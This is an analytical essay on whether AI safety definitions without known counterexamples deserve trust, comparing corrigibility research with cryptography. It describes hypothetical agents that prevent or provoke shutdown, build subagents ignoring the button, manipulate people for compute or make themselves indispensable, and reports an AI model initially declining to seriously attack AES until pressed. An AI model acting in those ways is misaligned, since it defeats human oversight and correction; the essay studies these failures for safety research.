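Optimizers can search more powerfully than reviewers, which supports this argument, but Armstrong's examples are small worlds where the parts for a second robot are nearby and A can predict exactly what that robot will do. With many auxiliary goals, the second robot would have to keep A's ability to achieve each one steady. One reader asked how much this would limit the robot, and Armstrong answered that it would do so only mildly, because the penalty depends on A's abilities and not the robot's. An argument based on the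 agent's greater ability also applies to any definition, so it cannot show that a particular one is unsound.

The most useful evidence in this history is Armstrong's explanation of why the first formula failed. It applied equally to the revised formula, which still depended on what the agent could do in the future. Checking the revised formula against this explanation would have given readers good reason to doubt it before they saw a specific counterexample, whereas counting past repairs would not.

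Turner has since added a note to his revised proposal saying that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI system's goals. Armstrong's counterexamples also treat reward functions this way. If Turner is right, they shared a mistake that no exchange of counterexamples between them would have exposed.

Researchers still use the original formula. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations: the formula requires calculating the best attainable reward for each auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee how often violations will occur. It doesn't list the subagent problem. The paper replaces the attainable rewards with any score the designer supplies and adjusts λ during use, which limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is useful for outcomes that people can recognise as undesirable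 when they happen.

### Utility indifference and the shutdown button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

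*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues including Armstrong, examined a version of this idea. It listed five desiderata for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It should build other agents only if they also obey the button, and it should pursue its normal goal when nobody has pressed the button.

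A simple design gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a press. Soares and colleagues proved that if this reward is too low, the agent will accept a cost to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a cost to make them press it. Such an agent might even do harm on purpose to get itself shut down. Utility indifference adjusts the reward to the situation. If U_N is the agent's utility for its normal goal, U_S its utility for shutting down, and a its first action, the agent maximises

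- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if somebody does, where f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it will not sacrifice any progress toward its normal goal to change the probability of a press. They also showed that this does not satisfy both conditions about incentives, although it seems to.

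Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The formula gives the agent the same utility if the button is pressed, so building the arm has an expected utility of 10. The agent therefore arranges its own shutdown after every piece of bad news. In a richer setting, it might commit to destructive acts after a disappointment so that people would press the button for it.

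The theorem was correct, and it even implies this counterexample. According to the theorem, the agent prefers whichever action gives the higher E[U_N | no press], and the arm raises that value.

In another failure, the agent writes software for heavy machinery but makes no effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button, however dangerous it would be if they kept running, because f(a) compensates it for the loss. Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes agents act on false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open".

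*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews the later attempts. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference, under which an agent prepares for both possible instructions while ignoring its influence on which one it gets. This removes the incentive to build subagents that ignore the button, but does not ensure that the agent keeps people properly informed. Another 2016 proposal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has the agent learn a person's values from their behaviour. It satisfies all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in some toy problems, but the agent may ignore instructions if the person makes mistakes or if its initial beliefs are inaccurate. As of 2023, no algorithm had worked across all plausible toy examples.

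Carey and Everitt offer a definition of their own, shutdown instructability, with three conditions:

- The system shuts down whenever the person asks (obedience).
- The system ensures that the person asks whenever letting it continue would be worse for them than shutting it down (vigilance).
- Shutting it down would never leave the person below a neutral level of expected utility (caution).

The third condition is meant to close a loophole. Without it, a system could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person would never want to shut it down. A system that meets all three conditions provably leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average.

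Carey and Everitt also describe bad behaviour that their definition permits. A system that cures cancer could also manipulate a person into giving it more computing power, because the good outweighs the bad. This is a counterexample by the standard of Soares and colleagues, who rule out manipulation. The definition is also difficult to apply directly, because that requires knowing the person's true values. Anyone who knew those could build a system to pursue them without needing instructions.

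Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks why these attempts keep failing. He proves three theorems about agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers it unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers that. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more an agent cares about the future, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

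We can be sure that an agent won't interfere with the button only if we are sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that a useful agent could clearly be trained to violate and whose violation would clearly help. Reviewers can quickly test a new proposal by checking it against the conditions. If the proposed agent satisfies all of them, the proposal probably has a counterexample, even if nobody has thought of one yet.

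### A prize and a conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report that introduced the Builder and the Breaker. In early 2022 it offered prizes for methods of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round drew 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. ARC promised to publish summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples.

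One idea was that a person might be able to inspect two versions of the part of the AI that answers questions and tell which one reports honestly. In the online discussion, someone replied that a reliable way to do this would basically solve the problem. But every method proposed so far had a counterexample, and the person might not think of a better one. This is a demanding standard because it doesn't assume that anyone will find a better method than those already proposed.

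Producing a counterexample took little effort. One participant spent about five hours with the report, then wrote a proposal and a counterexample to it in an hour. Another submitted two rough ideas, which ARC thought existing counterexamples already covered. Reviewers with a list of known counterexamples can therefore reject many new proposals quickly.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 agenda is a small test of expert review, because seven people whom she thanks by name reviewed a draft before publication. The agenda includes a measure of how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal, and Kosoy asks whether one can work out the goal from the behaviour. She conjectured that if the same behaviour is optimal for two computable utility functions, the functions are locally equivalent, which roughly means that each is a rescaled version of the other near any possible history.

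A commenter then asked whether one could slightly change a utility function in situations that the optimal behaviour never reaches. If a Go program valued some bizarre position at −1.01 instead of −1, its winning strategy would stay the same. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and gave a simple counterexample. Setting any utility function to zero after some action that the optimal behaviour never takes leaves that behaviour optimal, but the new function is not equivalent to the original. She suggested some repairs, and another commenter argued that the conjecture also fails in a modified setting.

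The seven reviewers may not have checked this conjecture, which was one of many open problems in a long article. This is a common reason reviews miss simple errors, and a list of reviewers' names does not show who checked which parts.

In the same thread, a commenter claimed to have refuted Kosoy's statement that computable utility functions are always continuous. The proposed counterexample was a function whose value depends on whether the number 2 ever appears in an infinite sequence. Kosoy pointed out that no program can compute this function, because a program that hasn't yet found a 2 would have to read the whole sequence to be sure there isn't one. The commenter agreed. If nobody had checked the counterexample, readers might have rejected a correct statement.

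### Definitions of causation and knowledge

Definitions outside AI have been examined for longer and by more critics. Philosophers and computer scientists have long tried to define actual causation, or whether one particular event caused another. Suppose two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, but the second would have broken it anyway. The first throw was clearly the cause, yet a definition that counts an event as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it wrongly excludes that throw.

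Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential formal definition of causality in 2001. Hopkins and Pearl pointed out problems with it in 2003, and Halpern and Pearl updated it in 2005. Hiddleston, Hall and Weslake then found counterexamples to the update, the first in 2005. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern recounts this history and changes the definition again. He argues that the new version handles the known problems and agrees with its predecessors on the standard difficult examples.

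This is a better record than attainable utility preservation's, because the latest repair simplified the definition and kept what had worked. But it did not end the debate. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account, and compares twelve formal definitions. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, which gives that version some support, but the paper recommends a different one. The paper relies mostly on Halpern and Pearl's own examples and intuitions, so people who agree about most cases can still disagree about the definition.

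Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two cases that fit this definition but that most readers don't consider knowledge. In a similar case, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs, but none has won general agreement.

### A small and selected sample

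| Definition or claim | Proposed | Flaw found | Found by | Did a repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 2010 | 2015 | Soares and colleagues | In part: causal indifference fixed the subagent problem |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 2016 | 2017–2018 | Milli and colleagues; Carey | Not as of 2023 |
| Attainable utility preservation | 2018 | 2020 | Armstrong | No |
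| Turner's revised formula | 2020 | 2020 | Ofer and Armstrong | Turner had none when he recorded the flaw |
| Shutdown instructability | 2023 | 2023 | Carey and Everitt themselves | They left it open |
| Kosoy's conjecture | 2023 | After publication | A commenter | Unsettled |
| Halpern–Pearl definition | 2001 | 2003 | Hopkins and Pearl | No |
| Updated Halpern–Pearl definition | 2005 | 2005 onwards | Hiddleston, Hall, Weslake | Disputed: rivals to the 2015 version remain |
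| Knowledge as justified true belief | Long before 1963 | 1963 | Gettier | No agreed repair |

Every entry in the table has a known flaw, but this does not mean that every published definition does. There is a history to report in these cases because someone found a flaw. The cases are also too few and too different from one another to estimate how often published definitions are flawed.

These cases show how long a flaw can take to find. Five years passed between Armstrong's report on utility indifference and the paper by Soares and colleagues. The subagent counterexample appeared more than a year after Turner's proposal, although critics had been discussing the formula from the start. In both cases, a year without a counterexample was therefore weak evidence that the definition was sound. Authors and their close collaborators found several of the flaws in the table, probably because few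 other people understood the definitions well enough to find them.

Other definitions may go unrefuted because hardly anyone examines them. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that "shut down" is hard to define. If an AI is constructing a building, stopping its machines at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the site could take days and require part of the system to stay active. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt wrote that the problem of defining shutdown had still received only limited attention. A published definition could easily have gone unrefuted throughout that time because few people were examining it.

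Suppose researchers publish 1,000 safety definitions, of which 200 are sound. Serious reviewers examine 200 of the 1,000, chosen without regard to quality, and find a counterexample to 90% of the unsound ones. Of the 160 unsound definitions they examine, they refute 144 and miss 16. The 40 sound ones also survive, so 40 of the 56 survivors, or 71%, are sound. Nobody examines the other 800, of which 20% are sound. That leaves 856 definitions with no known counterexample, and 23% of them are sound. Someone who knows only that a definition has no published counterexample should therefore give it a 23% chance of being sound, and needs evidence that serious reviewers tried to break it before raising that to 71%.

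## The record of cryptography and software audits

Cryptographers keep unusually good records of failed attacks. In their public competitions, designers publish their systems and rivals try to break them, so anyone can count how many remain unbroken years later. Participants also largely agree on what counts as a break, which makes these counts a useful guide to how reliable a clean review is under good conditions.

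### Sixty-nine submissions

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted 69 systems that cryptographers had submitted as possible replacements. Most were for encryption, and the rest were for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts how many of these systems researchers had broken by November 2023.

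Each team claims a particular kind of security for its submission. Bernstein calls a system broken if researchers have publicly shown that breaking that security takes less work than finding a key of the standard cipher AES-128, a task NIST estimated at about 2¹⁴³ basic operations. He applies the test to the smallest version each team proposed. If the literature leaves any doubt, he counts the system as unbroken, and he warns that the true failure rates could be much higher.

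| Group | Systems | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Those still unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Those NIST picked for round 2 | 28 | 10 (36%) |

Some of these breaks are impractical. The attack on EMBLEM may need up to 2¹³⁶ operations, far more than anyone can perform. But for 20 of the 33 systems, researchers either demonstrated an attack or showed that one would be very fast. Six of those 20 had survived the first round, including Rainbow, whose secret key an attacker can find on a laptop in a weekend.

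These counts give a rough value of d, the detection probability, for a year of public attack by specialists. Reviewers broke 21 systems in the first round, and at least 33 were breakable, so d was at most 64%. A submission had at most a 52% chance of being secure before the round, and at most a 75% chance if it survived. Both figures will fall if researchers break more of the systems.

The systems NIST chose failed more often than the full set of survivors. NIST kept 10 of the 12 systems that later failed, but only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculates that random picks would do this badly less than 1% of the time, although he concedes that the calculation treats failures as independent. Four of the 10 were closely related and fell to the same attack. Counting those four as one system lowers the failure rate from 10 out of 28 (36%) to 7 out of 25 (28%).

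He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast systems, and that faster systems may be less secure. Another possibility is that NIST's choice led more people to attack the systems it picked. In that case, the systems it dropped look safer than they are. Only two of those 20 have failed, but fewer people kept trying to break them.

Bernstein has an interest in the matter, because he helped design several of the submissions and has gone to court to obtain NIST's records. But he lists the attack behind each classification, so readers can check his count. His later paper, *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026), still puts the share of submissions that researchers broke within five years at about half. The AES competition had a similar record on a smaller scale. Bernstein had earlier estimated from its 15 entries that a new cipher has about a one-in-three chance of a public break within a year.

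### SIKE

SIKE, an encryption system based on hidden maps between elliptic curves, was one of the systems that survived longest before failing. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying method in 2011, and cryptographers had studied it for 11 years when NIST advanced SIKE to its fourth round in July 2022. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that found the secret key of the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a fast attack. An improved version soon broke a much larger key in 11 seconds.

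The earlier reviews had given people reasons to trust SIKE more. According to Bernstein, one public comment in the first round reviewed reasons to think that SIKE's designers had underestimated how hard it was to attack. Such estimates compare how much computation known attacks require. Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, but nobody in those 11 years had seen how to use it to attack SIKE.

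A few more specialists working on the known attacks on SIKE would probably have found nothing, and their failure would have looked like further evidence that it was secure. The break of SIKE alone is weak evidence about how reliable NIST's choices were, because NIST advanced very few systems to that round. Bernstein adds that any procedure that removes broken systems will have a perfect record when it makes its selection, because the failures show up only later.

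### Proofs that missed the attack

SIKE failed because a problem that cryptographers believed to be hard turned out to be easy. A closer parallel to an unsound safety definition is a system that has every property proved for it but still doesn't protect its users.

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, researchers proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker could still read some of the traffic.

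The attacker blocks the phone's last message, so the access point gets no reply and resends its own previous message. When the phone receives it again, it installs the same key a second time and resets a counter. Encryption under one key is safe only if this counter never repeats a value, so the reset lets the attacker decrypt some packets.

The key stays secret throughout the attack, and both sides are who they claim to be. The theorem was therefore correct, and the attack is a counterexample to the security definition it used. The proof's model covered how the two sides agree on a key but left out what a device does when it installs one. The flaw was in one of the world's most widely used security protocols, yet it went unnoticed for 12 years after the proof.

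A simple patch now stops devices from resetting the counter for a key they already use. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a proof for the patched protocol, using a model that includes key installation. Cryptographers can therefore improve a definition after a failure, but the new proof still applies only to what its model covers.

OCB2, a method of encrypting and authenticating messages, failed because of a mistake in its security proof. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who gets one chosen message encrypted can forge another. Later work extended the attack to reading secret messages.

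OCB2 uses its main component in two ways. Its proof relied on a theorem that holds only if an attacker can never trigger both uses with the same setting, but a forged message can do this. Nobody noticed for 14 years. A computer check of every step in the proof would probably have caught the mistake, but it would have accepted the proof for WPA2.

AI systems have begun to find similar mistakes. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper on CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests for AI models. The models found an apparently unknown error in the published security proof of KINDI, one of the 69 systems submitted to NIST. Anyone who trusted KINDI partly because of its proof was relying on a faulty argument, although the error does not by itself provide an attack and Bernstein counts KINDI as unbroken.

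Verified software has had failures too. The developers of libcrux, a cryptographic library, said they had formally verified that it was functionally correct. In 2026, a researcher reported two vulnerabilities in its code for ML-DSA, a signature standard that came out of the NIST competition. Bernstein considers neither severe, because they don't let attackers forge a signature on a message of their choice.

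### The dispute over provable security

In 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began a series of papers criticising provable security in cryptography. A typical provable-security theorem shows that anyone who could break a system in a specified way could also solve some mathematical problem. Koblitz and Menezes objected that the problem may turn out to be easy, that real attackers may not behave as specified, and that the guarantee may be too weak to mean anything at the key sizes people use. They also pointed out that mistakes in such proofs can go unnoticed for years. For example, the encryption method OAEP became popular after a 1994 paper gave a proof of its security, and Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof only in 2001.

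The cryptographer Ivan Damgård defended security proofs by citing an attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. The attack targeted an older standard for RSA encryption that had no security proof. Bleichenbacher sent a server many altered versions of an encrypted message and watched which ones it rejected as badly formatted. The responses let him decrypt the original without solving the hard problem behind RSA. Damgård argued that a proof would have ruled out any attack that bypassed this problem. In his experience, design errors usually lead to such attacks, so he thought cryptographers should design systems with the aim of proving them secure.

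Bernstein thinks neither side has the data to settle the matter. Damgård's claim about what usually happens rests on isolated examples. Koblitz and Menezes list many failures of systems with proofs, but they don't count how often systems without proofs fail, so the list cannot show whether proofs help. Bernstein also notes that a rule requiring a proof would need to specify what kind, because one can always prove that a system is as secure as itself.

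Koblitz and Menezes are right that a proof cannot validate its own assumptions, and WPA2 is a clear example. Damgård's argument is also persuasive, because a correct proof rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has imagined. A proof would give reviewers of a safety definition the same benefit, which is much of why Kosoy wants proofs.

### How long software flaws last

Software offers more data about how long flaws survive. Bernstein draws on a 2021 study by Blessing, Specter and Weitzner of 312 vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. For the 201 vulnerabilities in three of these libraries, the fix was released an average of 5.1 years after the flawed code. A study of nearly 12,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects also found an average of slightly over five years.

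Bernstein models this as a 20% chance each year that somebody finds and fixes a given flaw. Under this model, a flaw has a 33% chance of lasting more than five years and an 11% chance of lasting more than ten. Suppose a program has a 0.1 chance of being free of flaws and otherwise contains exactly one. Ten years without a discovery raise the probability that it is free of flaws to 0.51, the same result as when ten independent reviewers with a d of 0.2 find nothing.

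Even these averages understate how long flaws last, because they leave out the flaws that no one has found yet.

Ordinary tests are poor at catching some of the worst flaws. Dilithium, the system that became ML-DSA, came with two official programs in 2017. Both had a bug that used each secret random number twice, and both passed the tests supplied with the submission. Comparing the two programs would have shown matching behaviour, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Bernstein made a similar change to ML-DSA code and found that an attacker with two signatures needs one second on a laptop core to get what is needed to forge more. The altered program still works with correct software and passes typical tests.

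A long clean record can nevertheless be good evidence. Ed25519 is an older signature system that Bernstein helped design. He searched a public database for reported vulnerabilities mentioning it and found only three potentially severe ones in Ed25519 libraries. Several major libraries have supported the system since 2013–2015, and a public list names about 700 things that use it. Bernstein argues that if a quarter of the libraries had started with a severe flaw, people would have found many of those flaws by now.

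He rejects the same argument for ML-DSA. Its libraries are so new that he calls the absence of known vulnerabilities in one of them "uninformative", and he estimates that about a quarter of them start with a severe flaw. He bases this estimate on general rates of errors per line of code, so it could be far off. But his reasoning about the two systems is consistent, because only Ed25519 has had enough users and time for a severe flaw to be discovered.

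### Whether more reviewers find more bugs

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Many companies now test this idea by paying outsiders for each vulnerability they report. In a 2017 study of 35 such bug-bounty programmes, Thomas Maillart and colleagues found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly, and that higher rewards can hardly make up for the drop. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to switch to newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs remain.

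Having more researchers look for bugs helps, because newcomers bring different skills. But when a bug bounty programme stops receiving reports, the researchers may have moved on to easier targets. Similarly, a year without new objections to a safety definition may mean that critics have made the obvious ones and turned to newer proposals.

In 2020, Marcel Böhme, who developed the species-counting approach to fuzzing, and Brandon Falk ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to measure how much computing power further discoveries require. To find a fixed number of additional vulnerabilities in the same time, they had to multiply the number of machines by a constant factor. If each doubling reveals five more vulnerabilities, for example, finding 50 more takes about 1,000 times as many machines.

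This result means that after the first large effort, a modest increase in the same kind of testing adds little to d. Attackers with far more computing power could still keep finding new flaws long after the original testers have stopped. The experiments used automated testing that generates inputs partly at random, so they don't measure what a reviewer with a new idea could find.

### What AI systems have found

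HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST competition for signature systems. According to Encryption Consulting, NIST cut the field from 14 candidates to nine in May 2026 and kept HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that experts had reviewed HAWK for two years when the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

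The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, which the designers offered as a practice target, the expected number of operations needed to find the key dropped from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) puts the running time at about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The versions meant for real use are still impractical to attack. Doubling their keys would restore the intended security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

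Others could check the result quickly. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, reports that a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours of its publication, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the system the next morning. Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, before it was public.

On his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's structure would permit an attack, but nobody had found one. Even one of the AI agents working on the problem dismissed the idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. Two years of expert review had therefore missed a flaw that people could have found with known methods.

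Human researchers also weakened two of HAWK's competitors, MAYO and SNOVA. Heiser (2025), in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, described a recent attack that significantly affected both. NIST still advanced them the following May, so a candidate can survive a round of the competition even after an attack has weakened it.

Mythos Preview had much less success against AES. At first the model would not seriously try, because it considered improvement impossible. It wrote in one message that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to keep looking. A long record of surviving attacks can discourage further attempts, and time that passes without serious attempts does not strengthen that record.

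When the model did persist, it made an existing attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. The faster attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, and Green questions how much of the speedup would remain if anyone could run the attack.

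Cryptographers have studied LEA, a cipher for small devices, much less than AES. According to Anthropic, the best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁸⁶ operations, while Mythos Preview's attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. These results are preliminary, but the model improved on known attacks far more for LEA than for AES, as one would expect if experts had already found most of the available improvements to attacks on AES over decades of study.

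Anthropic also states that the model found vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company gave it, including several major cryptographic libraries. Those flaws were programming errors, whereas the attack on HAWK exploits its design. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such claims, and its report covers its best attacks rather than every attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. The HAWK attack is better evidence than the general claim because anyone can run the code.

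### Why AES has earned trust

AES has been a standard since 2001, and the full cipher has withstood every serious public attack, as well as secret testing by the US National Security Agency. Attackers have strong reasons to try to break it because it protects so much valuable information. The best known attack on all ten rounds is only a few times faster than trying every key.

Cryptographers can also see how close attacks have come to breaking the full cipher. A 2013 attack covered seven of the ten rounds, and Mythos Preview's improvement 13 years later covers the same seven. If attacks had progressed to eight rounds and then nine, that would have been a warning. Because the cipher has not changed since 2001, every failed attack since then is evidence about the version in use today. A safety definition that its drafters patch every year has no such continuous record.

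During the AES competition, evaluators accepted a claim that table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks. Researchers later recovered AES keys by measuring how long such lookups take. The evaluators had an incomplete idea of what an attacker could observe, so they missed that programs using these lookups could be insecure even though the mathematical function remained secure.

Factoring large numbers has been a famous problem since 1977, when RSA made it the basis of an encryption system. Its difficulty has held up reasonably well. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number of the type RSA uses, but keys in common use have 617 digits. In Cryptography Engineering, Green is more cautious about public-key systems such as RSA than about ciphers such as AES. Public-key systems need a mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and he thinks too few people have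 studied even the older ones to rule out good attacks.

Decades of failed attacks on factoring with ordinary computers are also no evidence of security against an attacker with a quantum computer. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor efficiently. Bernstein thinks there is an even chance that attackers will secretly have such a machine by 2029, three years before a public demonstration. Other experts' estimates vary widely, and the median answer in a 2022 survey was 2037.

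### What is different about a safety definition

Safety definitions attract far fewer reviewers than ciphers. One writer on an alignment forum offered $1,000 to anyone who could change his mind and reported that nobody had tried, although he had announced the offer only on his profile page. Another participant suggested raising the reward for breaking a proposal until its survival became strong evidence. This could help if enough people with suitable skills took part and could agree on who had won.

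When only the drafter has looked for flaws, the lack of known counterexamples is almost worthless as evidence. *AI safety mindset*, an article on how to think about failures in AI systems, quotes someone who invented a cipher as a student in the 1970s and was sure that even government agencies could not crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in several introductory textbooks.

A break in a safety definition is also harder to recognise. The HAWK attack took others a few hours to confirm, because a program either finds the key or doesn't. The AES attack took weeks to check, even though the question was purely mathematical. If an AI system makes itself indispensable, people may never agree on whether it has violated a safety definition's purpose, because the answer depends on what they want. Some counterexamples will therefore remain in dispute, and reviewers may dismiss others before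 anyone examines them properly.

Cryptographers can attack a real cipher at full strength without harming anybody. Testing a safety definition this way would require a very powerful optimizer, which might cause the harm the definition is supposed to prevent. Tests with weaker systems are safer, much as attacks on seven rounds of AES are easier than attacks on ten. But each round of AES performs almost the same operation, so cryptographers have some basis for judging how much protection an extra round adds. No comparable measure exists for optimizers, whose behaviour can change abruptly as their search power grows, as in the earlier one-in-a-billion example.

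Another difference is that a cipher's designers decide how much computation it must withstand and choose the key size accordingly. If attacks improve gradually, the designers can use longer keys, as HAWK's designers could have done. Drafters of a safety definition usually don't know how powerful the future optimizer will be, and most definitions have no setting they could increase to compensate. A quantilizer comes closest to having one, since its designers can limit its search directly.

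A clean record could mean more for a safety definition than for a cipher in one respect, because a known flaw is less likely to stay secret. A researcher who finds a flaw in a safety definition normally wants to publish it, whereas spies who break a cipher have good reason to keep quiet. The National Security Agency began using one set of internet attacks in 2005, and the public learned of them only from documents that Edward Snowden released in 2013.

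Green thinks the new AI tools came at a good time for cryptography because many post-quantum systems are still under review, so their designers can fix or abandon them before anyone depends on them. Reviewers of safety definitions can use the same tools, but HAWK was a favourable target partly because the AI could test its attack by running it.

### Judging Kosoy's comparison

Kosoy compares safety research to cryptography in two places, and the record supports one comparison much better than the other. Where nobody can prove that an algorithm satisfies a safety definition, she would accept a well-tested conjecture that it does. Such a conjecture is a mathematical statement, so reviewers can search for counterexamples by machine and check any they find. If it survived attacks by as many specialists as have attacked AES, it could deserve similar trust. During the conjecture's first years,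 the NIST submissions would be a better guide to how far to trust it, because at least a quarter of the systems that survived a year of expert attack later proved breakable.

Kosoy also expects the definitions to improve until critics find no obvious faults. The history of cryptography gives some support for this. Christiano has described early cryptographers as telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and those stories gradually became precise definitions. By the early 1990s, researchers had defined security against attackers who can submit altered messages for decryption. Engineers soon learned from Bleichenbacher's attack why this mattered. Many teams in the NIST competition still aimed for that standard in 2017.

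Real attacks showed cryptographers what their models had left out, and engineers could then repair the systems. When WPA2 failed after 12 years, a software update fixed it. Safety researchers may not get that chance, because if an AI system with great power over its surroundings exposes the flaw in its safety definition, people may be unable to correct it. When a reader asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography did not make him much more pessimistic about alignment, he said he wasn't sure.

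AES has "very strong evidential support" because it has stayed the same through 25 years of attack, but no published safety definition has that kind of support yet. Researchers broke about half of the first-round submissions to NIST, and a new definition that a few dozen people have read is much closer to one of those submissions than to AES.
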